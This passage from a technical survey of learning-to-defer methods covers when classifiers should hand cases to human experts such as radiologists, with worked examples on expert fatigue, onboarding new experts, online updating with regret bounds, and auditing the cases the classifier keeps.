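The advantage shrank because the rule had learned to defer to the expert at full accuracy and kept doing so after the drop. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped further, and without it the recurrent rule would have done slightly worse than the ordinary one for the third worker. But feedback could not restore the whole advantage in so short a time. An expert who is right 95% of the time has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake in five answers, and one whose accuracy has dropped to 80% has a 67% chance. Five answers are therefore too few to tell the two apart reliably,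 even if someone checks each one immediately.

Delays reduced the value of feedback more than errors did. For the first worker, feedback was normally worth 0.36 points. It was still worth 0.27 when 30% of the results were wrong, but only 0.15 when results arrived every ten steps. In a hospital, where a biopsy result can take days, feedback would be little help in judging a radiologist's current condition.

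Sessions longer than those in training are another risk. When Mou and colleagues added ten steps and shifted the expert's accuracy by up to 10 points, the recurrent rule fell as much as 1.6 points behind the ordinary one for the third worker. The rule with separate outputs reused its last output for the extra steps and stayed ahead of the ordinary rule in every case. A team that expects longer sessions should prefer this simpler design or collect training data from longer shifts. Before using either rule, it can check whether the accuracy curve fitted to some sessions predicts the others.

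### When deferral itself tires the expert

In these experiments, the expert's accuracy depended on time. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead assume that it depends on how many cases the system has already deferred. Each deferral then affects later ones, so the best choice for the current case may not give the best results over the whole day.

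Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of the first 50 deferred scans and 70% of any after that. The classifier is 85% accurate on the 50 scans that arrive in the morning and 60% accurate on the 50 that arrive in the afternoon. Deferring whenever the radiologist is currently more accurate than the classifier sends all 100 scans to the radiologist and adds 2.5 correct answers in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. Deferring only the afternoon scans adds 15 and requires half as many readings.

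Zhang and colleagues train a deferral rule by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries sequences of decisions and learns from the accuracy of the whole session. The rule receives the image and the number of cases deferred so far, and training keeps the deferral rate between two limits. The simulated experts improve at first and then tire; one starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. On four image datasets, the rule was more accurate than existing methods at the same deferral rates, including when experts tired in patterns not seen in training.

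The other methods had no information about workload, so the rule was likely to have some advantage in a simulation where workload determined accuracy. The simulation also leaves out short breaks, because experts recover only between sessions. The rule counts cases but receives no feedback on the answers, so it cannot detect when a person tires unusually early.

### Inferring a new expert's abilities

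When one radiologist replaces another, the first one's record no longer applies. A team could fit a deferral rule to the average expert, but this fails if experts differ widely. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with three simulated experts who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. On one group of cases, the classifier can only guess. The rule for the average expert deferred some of these cases to the worst expert, who did far worse than guessing, and left some to the classifier when the best expert was available.

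Their alternative adds a second input to the deferral rule, a summary of the current expert's recent answers.

1. Collect a small set of cases with the correct label and the expert's answer for each. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a doctor could read some old cases as a warm-up before a shift.
2. Use a neural network to turn each of these cases into a list of numbers, and average the lists.
3. Give the deferral rule this average along with the features of the new case.
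4. Train the whole system on many experts, so that it learns what a given record implies about an expert's future answers.

A plain average over an expert's past cases can hide a speciality, so a refined version uses an attention mechanism to give more weight to cases that resemble the new one. If the new image shows a car, the expert's record on cars counts most. A simpler approach is to start with the rule for the average expert and fine-tune it on the new expert's answers.

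Tailor and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and photographs of skin lesions, with 50 answers per expert for the first two and 140 for the third. Each simulated expert was perfect on one class (five for traffic signs) and had a set chance of being right on the rest. The gain over the average-expert rule was largest when that chance was 10%, which made the experts very different, and shrank as they became more alike. The network that summarises an expert's answers did better than fine-tuning. The attention mechanism helped in a further test, where experts were perfect on 12 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 but the system saw only 20 broader categories.

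These specialists are unusually easy to recognise. Fifty answers over ten classes give about five per class, and an expert who mostly guesses would get all five right less than one time in a thousand. Telling a radiologist who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time takes far more answers. Half of the experts in the tests had also taken part in training, so the results mix new experts with familiar ones.

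### Removing class names from the rule

A network trained on a few experts can learn a deferral rule that fails for new ones. If every specialist in the training data is best at recognising melanoma, the rule can learn to defer whenever the number for melanoma skill is high. A new doctor who specialises in a different lesion has the high number in another position, which the rule may ignore. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (ICLR 2026) identifies this shortcut as a flaw in earlier designs and removes the class names from the rule's input.

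The system first estimates the expert's accuracy on each class with a Bayesian formula, an approach that *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) also took. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and the expert got t of n cases right, the estimate is

(α + t) / (α + β + n)

With α = β = 1, an expert who gets 4 out of 5 answers right has an estimated accuracy of 71%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. With 16 out of 20 right, the estimate is 77% and the standard deviation is about 9 points.

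According to Papernotes' summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, the deferral rule then receives only six numbers:

- the classifier's probability for its own top class, and for the class the expert is best at
- the expert's estimated accuracy on each of those two classes
- the variance of each of those two estimates.

Swapping the names of two classes throughout would leave all six unchanged, so the rule's decisions cannot depend on a particular class. Training also needs fewer expert labels. On a set of blood cell images, each expert labeled 120 images instead of all 11,959.

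Papernotes gives a score that summarises system accuracy across all deferral rates. The table compares it with the better of two versions of Tailor and colleagues' method.

| Images | New experts | Identity-free rule | Tailor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Similar to those in training | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Skin lesions | Different from those in training | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Blood cells | Similar to those in training | 0.81 | 0.78 |
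| Blood cells | Different from those in training | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Noisy photographs | Different from those in training | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The photographs came with answers from real people, but the medical experts were simulated. The advantage was largest for experts unlike those in training, as the explanation predicts. It disappeared for simulated experts whose skill varied less across classes.

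The drawback is that the system records an expert's reliability only by class. A radiologist who recognises pneumonia well in adults but badly in children gets a single figure for pneumonia, so the rule can't use that difference to choose which scans to send them.

### Choosing an expert without training a rule

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a trained deferral rule. The system lists the plausible labels for each case and decides the case itself if there is only one. If there are several, it looks for the expert who is best at telling those labels apart.

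Each expert's score, called segregativity, is the share of past cases that the expert got right, counting only cases in which both the correct label and the expert's answer are on the current list. If the list contains melanoma and ordinary mole, the system chooses a dermatologist who is right on 90% of such cases over one who is right on 75%, even if the second is more accurate over all lesions. An expert can be removed without further work, and adding one requires only a set of that person's answers.

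The score can overstate an expert's accuracy because it leaves out answers that are not on the list. Suppose that out of 100 past cases with one of the two labels, a dermatologist named the right label in 50, the other label in 10 and some other lesion in 40. The score is 50 out of 60, or 83%, although the dermatologist was right only half the time. The score is a fair measure only if experts must choose from the list.

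Bary and colleagues compared their system against learned rules that choose among several experts. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, one of three classifiers.

| | Accuracy | Share deferred | Answers needed per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, conformal method | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10, best learned rule | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 |
| Skin lesions, conformal method | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |
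| Skin lesions, best learned rule | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |

The learned rules might not have needed all of those answers, so the researchers retrained one of them on smaller sets. They estimate that it would need at least 17,196 answers per expert on CIFAR-10 to be reliably better than the conformal method with 1,500. Their headline figure of 91.3% fewer answers comes from this comparison. When the classifier was trained separately first, the learned rule needed at least 11,407 answers, so the conformal method used 87% fewer. Both estimates come from one dataset of simple photographs, on which the best expert alone was right 99% of the time. The skin lesion experts were simulated.

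The method has two limitations in a hospital. It defers every case with more than one plausible label, even if no available expert is better than the classifier. And when a task has only two labels, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, both are plausible in every deferred case. Each expert's score then covers all of their past answers, so the system sends every deferred scan to the expert with the best overall record.

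### Bringing in a new expert

The number of answers a new expert should give depends on how finely the system needs to tell experts apart. The table assumes seven classes, a true accuracy of 80%, and a normal radiologist workload of 50 scans a day, the figure Zhang and colleagues give.

| Answers per class | Total answers | Standard error of accuracy on one class | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
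| 5 | 35 | 18 points | less than 1 |
| 20 | 140 | 9 points | about 3 |
| 80 | 560 | 4.5 points | about 11 |

Twenty answers per class is a reasonable start. Bary and colleagues used that number for skin lesions, where accuracy levelled off at about 10 per class, but they needed 80 per class on CIFAR-10. Twenty will reveal a marked speciality or weakness, but not a difference of 10 points. If only the overall comparison with the classifier matters, the paired test described earlier needs roughly 150 to 300 cases to detect a 10-point difference.

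1. Choose old cases with reliable labels, balanced across classes, and include some that the system would keep. Add groups on which experts are likely to differ, such as children's scans.
2. Have the newcomer read them blind, over several days and at different times of day, so that the estimate includes the effects of tiredness.
3. Until the answers exist, route cases as if the newcomer were an average past expert. This is reasonable only for someone with similar training who has the same information about patients. If that is in doubt, or if a mistake would be serious, have an established expert read the deferred cases as well.
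4. Combine the average with the newcomer's answers as they arrive, and switch to the individual estimate gradually.
5. Repeat a shorter test after a long absence, a change of equipment or a change in the information the expert receives.

Step 4 can use the Bayesian formula to combine earlier radiologists' accuracy with the newcomer's results. Suppose earlier radiologists averaged 80% accuracy on a certain kind of scan, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between them. That prior carries as much weight as about 43 answers. If the newcomer gets 12 of the first 20 right, the estimate falls to 74%. If the classifier is right on 77% of these scans, the system would at first defer them to the newcomer, then begin to leave them to the classifier. If past radiologists had differed more, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same 20 answers would lower the estimate to 65%.

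Step 3 matters because a learned rule may behave unpredictably when it has no record of an expert's past answers. In that situation, the network of Tailor and colleagues kept nearly 99% of cases for the classifier. They consider this safe, but it means the classifier gets no help with the cases it handles worst. They also suggest keeping a second rule, fitted to the average expert, for new experts.

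Once the new expert starts work, a team can check for drift by mixing cases with known labels into the expert's normal list. If the expert's accuracy drops from 90% to 75%, an alarm triggered by five or more errors in 20 such cases will detect the drop 59% of the time. If accuracy stays at 90%, the alarm will still go off 4% of the time. This check is useful for tracking changes over weeks but too slow to catch a decline that lasts an afternoon. Mou and colleagues warn that such records could also be used to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond periodic tests with an algorithm that keeps learning as experts join and leave.

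## Updating the deferral rule from feedback after deployment

A system that keeps learning after deployment can use only the outcomes it observes, and its own decisions affect which ones those are. It gets no expert judgments on the cases it doesn't defer, and often nobody checks the classifier's answers to those cases either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that, without further assumptions, an algorithm can learn nothing about a group whose true labels it never observes.

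*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) notes that some researchers study systems that receive a label only when they predict, and others study systems that receive one only when they abstain. The methods in this section also differ in the feedback they require.

| Method | Feedback on a kept case | Feedback on a deferred case |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from reviews alone | None | The correct label, after a delay |
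| Online learning with varying experts | Whether the system's answer was right | Whether the chosen expert was right |
| Forecasting with a state-space model or with corrected answers | The true outcome | The true outcome and the chosen expert's forecast |

### How a rule can stop learning

Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of young children's scans, radiologists are always right, and each consultation counts as 0.25 errors. The system should defer these scans, because using the classifier's answer instead gives an average of 0.40 errors per scan. The classifier's accuracy on them is unknown at first, so the system defers the first five and compares the classifier's answers with the radiologist's. There is a 34% chance that the classifier gets at least four right. If that happens, its estimated accuracy is at least 80%, above the break-even point of 75%, and the system stops deferring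 these scans. It then receives no more labels for them, so the estimate never changes. Over the next 10,000 such scans, not deferring adds the equivalent of 1,500 errors.

If the system instead underestimates the classifier's accuracy, the error corrects itself. For example, if the classifier were right 90% of the time but got only three of the first five cases right, the system would continue to defer, and the new labels would raise its estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

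*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with language models. A model answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. A simulated expert who was always right answered the deferred questions. An error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and questions waiting in the queue added a small cost. Regret was the total cost minus the cost of a benchmark rule that was given the model's accuracy at every confidence level from the start. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, a greedy rule, which relied on its current averages, deferred between 15% and 31% of questions. Its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 and was generally higher in runs that deferred a smaller share of questions.

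Their remedy is to replace the average with a pessimistic estimate. If the model got a share p of n labelled questions right, the system uses the lowest accuracy q for which

n · [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ log T + log log T

where T is the total number of cases. The expression in brackets measures how poorly an accuracy of q would explain the observed p. In the example with T = 10,000, four right answers out of five give an estimate of only 3%, so the system continues to defer. If the classifier's accuracy were really 90%, the estimate would pass 75% after about 160 labels. The unnecessary consultations would cost the equivalent of 24 errors, a small price for avoiding a loss of 1,500.

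The table shows regret after 100,000 questions. The frozen rule never learns and treats the share of matching answers as the model's accuracy.

| Questions and model | Frozen rule | Greedy updates | Pessimistic updates | Less pessimistic updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, Qwen3-4B | 2,579 | 2,237 | 100 | 40 |
| Advanced mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 232 | 1,057 | 424 | 108 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | 146 | 1,468 | 288 | 94 |

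On the medical questions, the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched, so the frozen rule deferred too rarely. On the mathematics problems, the share of matching answers predicted accuracy better, and the frozen rule beat both the greedy rule and the more pessimistic one.

A pessimistic accuracy estimate protects against bad luck early on but not against later drift. Once the estimate for a confidence level is above the break-even point, the system stops deferring at that level and gets no new labels that would reveal a later fall in accuracy. The theory of Saketos and colleagues assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes.

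Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, found another reason why a system may collect too few labels. A common approach sends a post to a reviewer if the review might plausibly prevent a serious mistake on that post, but ignores how the label would help classify later posts of the same type. Their algorithm therefore estimates how much the system could lose by wrongly keeping or removing posts of that type. If the possible loss is large, it gives one of those posts priority for review. Only one prioritized post can wait at a time, which leaves most of the reviewers' time for ordinary cases.

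Both methods treat the reviewer's answer as the truth, so every disagreement counts as a classifier error, even when the reviewer is wrong. Suppose a task has two labels, the classifier is right on 90% of cases and the reviewer on 80%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of cases, so the classifier appears to be 74% accurate and the reviewer perfect. A system that learned from these labels would defer cases the classifier should handle.

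### Online learning with varying experts

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, by Montreuil and colleagues, covers deferral to several fallible experts who are not always available. For each case, the system's possible actions are to predict one of the labels or defer to one of the available experts. It receives bandit feedback, meaning it learns the result of the action it took but not what the alternatives would have produced.

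1. Give each available action a score, which is a weighted sum of the case's features plus a constant. Subtract the average score, so that the scores add up to zero. This doesn't change which action is highest.
2. With probability 1 − γ, take the action with the highest score. Otherwise, choose one of the available actions at random.
3. Observe whether the chosen label or expert was right.
4. Divide this result by the probability of having chosen that action. Use it to estimate the surrogate loss that the system would have computed if it had seen the results of all the actions.
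5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the estimated loss, and shrink them if they exceed a size limit.

Step 2 lets the system detect that an expert it has been avoiding has improved. Step 4 corrects for how rarely it consults that expert. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and the system chooses that expert with probability 0.02. Each right answer counts 50 times, so the average contribution is 0.02 × 0.80 × 50 = 0.80, the expert's true accuracy. The correction is right on average but noisy, because a single answer can change the weights a lot.

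The exploration probability γ falls over time. In the main theorem it is t^(−1/3) for the t-th case, capped at one half, so it is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

### What the regret bound covers

The theorem bounds the algorithm's expected regret by a constant times T^(2/3). The average regret per case therefore shrinks as T grows, but halving it takes about eight times as many cases. Doubling the number of actions multiplies the constant by about 2.8.

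Regret is measured against the best single linear rule for the whole stream, chosen with knowledge of every case. That rule can use the experts, as the algorithm can. If no linear rule does well on the stream, the algorithm can have low regret and still make poor decisions. The proof also requires two strong assumptions.

The first is that the surrogate gap is zero, so one set of weights must give the lowest possible expected surrogate loss on every case. With the surrogate used in the proof, if one of five actions is clearly best, it must score exactly 4 and each of the others −1. Linear scores change gradually with the features, so they can do this only in special cases, such as when the same action is always best.

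The second assumption is that the probability of each label depends only on the recorded state of the case, which can include the time, the available experts and anything else the system records. The mix of cases and the experts may change in any way. But the assumption fails if fraudsters change their methods and nothing in the record reflects it.

Under a further condition, regret grows only with √T, so halving the average regret takes four times as many cases. Each label's score is its probability of being correct, and each expert's score is 1 minus that expert's expected cost. The condition requires the best action's score to be at least 1 − 1/√T of the total, or 99% for 10,000 cases. The label scores alone add up to 1, so an expert's share can never exceed one half. The best action must therefore always be a label, and the experts must be nearly useless. With free consultation and 10,000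 cases, the available experts' chances of being right could add up to at most about 1%. This means the faster rate does not apply to any stream on which deferral would help. Montreuil and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical regime and do not claim that their test data meet it.

### Tests with news articles and photographs

The hardest test used 100,000 Reuters news articles in four categories. Each of three simulated experts started perfect on two categories and guessed on the others. Their specialities gradually moved to different categories, and their availability varied at random. System accuracy rose during the run, and experts were usually right on the cases they received. The experiment used a different update formula from the one in the theorem, and about 6% of its decisions were random.

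The other main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs labeled by many people. The researchers added visual noise to the images and grouped the human answers to form three experts. They also added errors outside each expert's four strong classes, which lowered the experts' average accuracy to 43–45%. The experts did not drift in this test. The comparison rule used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked an expert at random.

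| | Learned policy | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| System accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Share deferred | 95% | 55% |
| Average cost, with a fee of 0.05 per consultation | 0.395 | 0.413 |

The learned policy was better at choosing among experts, but it hardly used the classifier. At a fee above about 0.095, the confidence rule would have been cheaper if neither system had changed its decisions. The reported averages imply that the classifier was right on about 88% of the images the confidence rule left to it. A system that left those images to the classifier and used the learned policy to choose an expert for the rest would probably have beaten both. Neither test compared continual learning with a rule that is retrained periodically.

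### Learning from an archive of forecasts

Random exploration may be unnecessary if the outcome always becomes known and consulting one expert also provides information about the others. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, use an archive of every available expert's past forecasts and the outcomes. After deployment, the system receives every outcome but only the forecast it requests.

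The system learns a model with three hidden parts from the archive. The first is a shared state, which describes changes that affect all the experts, such as unusual weather. The second is a private state for each expert. The third is a regime, which determines how these states evolve and can switch from one period to the next.

The archive shows how the experts' forecasts are correlated. Suppose the forecasts of two experts, A and B, each have a standard deviation of 2 degrees around the model's predictions, and a correlation of 0.8. If the system consults A and A's forecast is 3 degrees higher than predicted, the model raises its prediction for B's forecast by 2.4 degrees, and the standard deviation for B falls to 1.2 degrees, even though the system hasn't consulted B. Because the hidden states persist, the update also improves later predictions. It applies even to an expert who is away,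 so the system has an up-to-date estimate when that expert returns.

For each expert, the system calculates the expected squared error plus the fee:

(E[H] − E[Y])² + Var(H) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(H, Y) + fee

H is the expert's forecast and Y is the outcome. The system chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, which may be its own forecast. The covariance term makes it more likely to choose experts whose forecasts rise and fall with the outcome, even if those forecasts are slightly too high or low on average.

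The researchers prove that regret grows no faster than √T under either of two sets of conditions. In the first, one of the fitted models is exact, and the outcomes reveal enough about the hidden state to show which option has the lowest loss. In the second, some fitted models are nearly exact, with errors within a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the archive is long enough to rule out the inaccurate models. Regret is measured against a benchmark that can change its choice every round but has only the information the system has collected, so failing to use an expert's improvement does not count as regret if no observation reveals it.

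Montreuil and colleagues compared the method with eight bandit algorithms on three real time series. The experts were four regression models.

| Series | Fee | State-space method | Best bandit algorithm | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.22 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 1.2% |
| Jena | 0 | 2.502 | 2.768 | 9.6% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 2.321 | 2.360 | 1.7% |

On the Delhi series, the method consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds. Consultation was free on the other two series, so the method consulted an expert in every round, and those results measure only its choice among experts. In another test on the Jena data, raising the fee from zero to 0.8 reduced the share of rounds with a consultation from 100% to 61%, and a fee of 6.4 reduced it to zero. Adding random exploration to the same model raised the cost on Jena from 2.502 to at least 2.766.

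A hospital would find it hard to build such an archive, since several radiologists would have to read the same old scans. The method predicts numbers, so a team would also have to adapt it for diagnoses. It suits settings such as energy or weather forecasting, where the experts are models and the outcome soon becomes known.

### Correcting an expert's answer

An expert with a predictable bias can be useful even if the raw answers are poor. Suppose the system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 3, while an expert's forecasts are 2 degrees too high on average, with a random error of variance 1. The expert's average squared error is 5, so consultation is never worthwhile if the system must use the answer unchanged. Subtracting 2 degrees from each of the expert's forecasts reduces that error to 1. Adding a consultation fee of 1 brings the total to 2, which is still less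 than the system's own 3.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns such corrections. Before it requests an answer, the system chooses the expert and fixes a formula for the correction. The formula uses the difference between the expert's answer and the system's own forecast, and can include squared and cubed terms. The system combines a formula fitted to that expert with one fitted to all experts, which helps with new experts.

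The feedback problem also arises here, because the system may stop consulting an expert before it has learned the full correction. If it has so far learned to subtract only 1 degree, the expert's remaining error is 2 and the fee brings the cost to 3, so consultation appears to gain nothing. To prevent this, the method gives less weight to results from experts it knows little about when it estimates their value. It also adds a bonus for experts whose value is uncertain, so it continues to consult those who might be useful.

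Total regret, measured against a benchmark that uses the best expert and the best permitted correction for each case, grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1). The proof assumes that the best correction follows a fixed formula based on recorded information, so it doesn't cover a bias that drifts for unrecorded reasons. It also assumes that the true outcome becomes known on every round, whether or not the system consults anyone.

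On four test streams, the method's cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven algorithms that used answers unchanged. Montreuil and colleagues then added the same correction to two other ways of choosing experts. Their own way matched the better of the two on three streams and beat both on the fourth, so most of the gain seems to come from the correction.

All of these experts were forecasting models, simulated sensors or other artificial sources. Correcting a person's answer raises a further problem. In the pneumonia example, the radiologist's reading of a deferred scan is final. A system that changed that reading would take the decision back from the radiologist, who might respond by reading scans differently.

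### Deferring early when a patient's condition changes

The methods so far treat the next case as unaffected by the current decision. In a course of treatment, waiting too long to involve a doctor can do lasting harm. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare deferring now with deferring one step later. (The fatigue-aware rule of Zhang and colleagues also plans ahead, but it tracks the expert's workload.)

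The system starts with a fixed treatment policy and records of how clinicians treated earlier patients.

1. Estimate how patients' conditions change after each treatment, separately for each time step. Draw many plausible versions of this model, to reflect the limited data.
2. Work backwards from the end of treatment. For each condition and time, calculate the expected long-term outcome if the system follows its own policy now, and if it defers now. Both calculations allow for later deferrals.
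3. Defer if deferral is better, after subtracting its cost, in more than a chosen share of the plausible models.

In a synthetic test, the policy made poor choices in several harmless states that could lead to a harmful one. The method deferred in the harmless states, while a version that used only immediate results did not defer until the harm had occurred.

The table gives the long-term outcome, where higher is better, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets.

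| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | Early deferral | Same method, assuming patients' dynamics never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 (51%) | 5.6 (100%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 (40%) | 34.3 (100%) |
| HIV, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 (34%) | 11.0 (63%) |
| HIV, different virus subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 (46%) | 4.3 (32%) |

The diabetes simulator gradually turned one adolescent patient into another, and a learned policy played the clinician. The HIV tests used records of 32,960 patients, whose viruses evolve in response to drugs. Neither the diabetes nor the HIV tests used the system to treat patients. In the first HIV test, the system's small advantage over the expert was within the margin of error.

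Joshi and colleagues learn their deferral rule entirely from old records because experimenting on patients would be unsafe. Their method can predict changes that earlier patients also went through, but it has no basis for predicting a new drug-resistant strain and doesn't update itself if one appears.

### When exploration is dangerous or labels are late

A regret bound limits the total loss over all cases, but not how that loss is distributed among patients. With the exploration schedule in the main theorem, two labels and three available experts, the algorithm for varying experts would act at random on about 690 of the first 10,000 scans. About 280 of these patients would get a random diagnosis, and about half of those diagnoses would be wrong, which no hospital could accept.

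A safer design explores only by deferring extra cases. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of the scans it keeps and the radiologist would be right on 90% of them. Deferring 200 of these scans at random would add 10 errors on average. If the radiologist instead reads them as an audit and both answers inform the final diagnosis, there may be no additional errors. The published regret bound doesn't cover this design, because its proof relies on trying every action at random, including predicting each label.

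Late labels are a separate obstacle. If a hospital performs 50,000 scans a year and confirms diagnoses after six months, the system will handle about 25,000 scans before the first label arrives. The bound for varying experts assumes that each result arrives before the next decision. Saketos et al. and Lykouris and Weng allow only for delay caused by the review queue.

Suppose an expert's accuracy is about 80% and falls by 1 percentage point a month, and the team gets 100 labels a month. A short window of recent labels gives a noisy estimate of the expert's current accuracy, while a long one includes outdated results. A window of about three months is best, with a typical error of 2.7 points. If labels arrive six months late, the typical error is at least 7.5 points for any window length. With an error that large, the team can easily misjudge whether the expert is more accurate than the classifier.

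If the rule for assigning labels changes, old labels can be worse than none. When a hospital adopts new criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, a system that keeps learning from all its past labels will adjust slowly to the new criteria. If the team knows the date of the change, it can discard the earlier labels or ask experts to relabel a sample. Otherwise, it first has to detect the concept shift from new labels.

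### Continual updating, periodic retraining or a frozen rule

*When to Retrain* (2026) distinguishes models that update after every labelled case from models that change only when a team retrains them. It simulates abrupt, gradual and recurring concept shift. Continual updating suits gradual change with prompt feedback, but it can do harm when the change recurs and feedback is late. For example, if the correct answers alternate between two patterns every 1,000 cases and labels arrive 1,000 cases late, a system that follows its newest labels will always use the wrong pattern.

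A frozen rule can also be better at first. In the two tests by Saketos and colleagues where the share of matching answers was a good guide to accuracy, the frozen rule had the lowest regret over 10,000 questions. The less pessimistic updating rule overtook it between 10,000 and 50,000 questions in one test and between 50,000 and 100,000 in the other. These tests had no drift, and drift would have favoured updating.

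| | Continual updating | Periodic retraining | Frozen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback needed | Prompt results, including some on actions the rule would not choose | A batch of recent labels and expert readings, including kept cases | None to operate, but a recent sample to check that it still works |
| Gradual change | Follows it if labels arrive quickly | Lags by the label delay and up to one retraining interval | Falls further behind |
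| Abrupt change | Slow if old data still count | Recovers once there are enough new labels | Needs replacement |
| Testing | The rule changes after each test | The team can test each version before release | One test is enough while conditions stay the same |
| Suitable uses | Forecasting, choosing between models | Medical imaging, fraud detection | Stable conditions or very few labels |

Periodic retraining seems the best default for most uses in which a mistake could injure someone. Between retrainings, the team can make small changes by hand, such as removing an expert whose accuracy has dropped or temporarily deferring every scan from a faulty machine.

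Before releasing a retrained rule, the team should compare it with the old one on recent cases. If the classifier and the experts have not changed, the two systems differ only on cases that one rule defers and the other leaves to the classifier. If the rules disagree on 5% of 4,000 recent scans, the team needs correct labels and radiologists' readings for only those 200.

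## Auditing kept cases and limiting the load on experts

Between retrainings, a team needs a way to notice when accuracy has fallen. The deferral rate is a poor signal of this, although it is the easiest figure to monitor because it needs no labels. It depends only on the inputs and the deferral rule, so it can stay the same while the classifier makes more errors, as in the three-region example. If a system defers the top 20% of cases each day, its deferral rate is constant by design.

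A system that escalates few cases may still be keeping hard ones. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* describes a 2026 test of an AI agent on 60 suspicious cases, half of them fraudulent. The system escalated two cases, both of which the agent had got wrong. The agent got 39 (67%) of the other 58 right. The researchers chose the escalation rule after seeing these cases, so the figures are only an illustration.

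### Sampling the kept cases

The alternative is to send experts a random sample of the cases that the deferral rule would leave to the classifier. The purpose is to measure how often the classifier is wrong on these cases, although random deferrals can also help a system learn.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 scans a month and keeps 8,000. Auditing 2% of the kept scans takes 160 extra readings. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of them, the audit will find about eight errors, and the 95% margin is

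1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 160) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The true error rate could then be from about 1.6% to 8.4%. A rise from 5% to 7% would mean 160 more wrong answers a month, but the audit would probably miss it. An alarm set at 14 or more errors would go off in 3% of months if the error rate stayed at 5%, in 23% if it rose to 7%, and in 74% if it doubled to 10%.

The next table shows the benefit of more readings. Each alarm goes off in at most 5% of months when the error rate is still 5%.

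| Share of kept scans audited | Readings a month | Margin at a 5% error rate | Chance of noticing a rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | ±3.4 points | 23% |
| 5% | 400 | ±2.1 points | 53% |
| 10% | 800 | ±1.5 points | 77% |
| 20% | 1,600 | ±1.1 points | 95% |

Experts who already read 2,000 deferred scans a month could probably fit in 160 more, but 1,600 would nearly double their work.

A stratified sample gives a more precise estimate from the same number of readings. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 17% of the 1,600 kept scans with the lowest confidence and on 2% of the other 6,400, which again makes 5% overall. Taking 64 scans from the first group and 96 from the second narrows the margin to ±2.9 points, which would take a simple random sample of about 217 scans to match. It also measures the error rate in the low-confidence group much more precisely. But a shift can also cause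 errors on scans where the classifier is confident, so the team should keep sampling the high-confidence group too.

To estimate the overall error rate, the team must weight each group's error rate by the group's size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), a study of a cybersecurity benchmark, rechecked 90 of 1,400 audit labels and found two errors. Both were among the 25 labels sampled from a group of 149 tasks. The estimated error rate is therefore (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, compared with an unweighted rate of 2/90 = 2.2%. According to the study, groups with no observed errors may still contain some. One group had no errors in 40 labels, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

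Accurate reference labels matter as much as sample size, because the audit counts the radiologist's mistakes as classifier errors. The same problem arises when a system learns from reviews. If the classifier and the radiologist are each right on 95% of kept scans and err independently, an audit of a two-label task will show an error rate of 9.5% instead of the classifier's true 5%. A second radiologist can settle the disagreements, which adds about 15 readings to an audit of 160 scans.

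Guaranteeing a low error rate would require auditing far more decisions than measuring the error rate would. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline. Random auditing must check 95% of decisions to keep final errors to 5% on average however bad the AI is. The paper's own methods use the AI's confidence to choose which decisions to check.

### Combining audits over time

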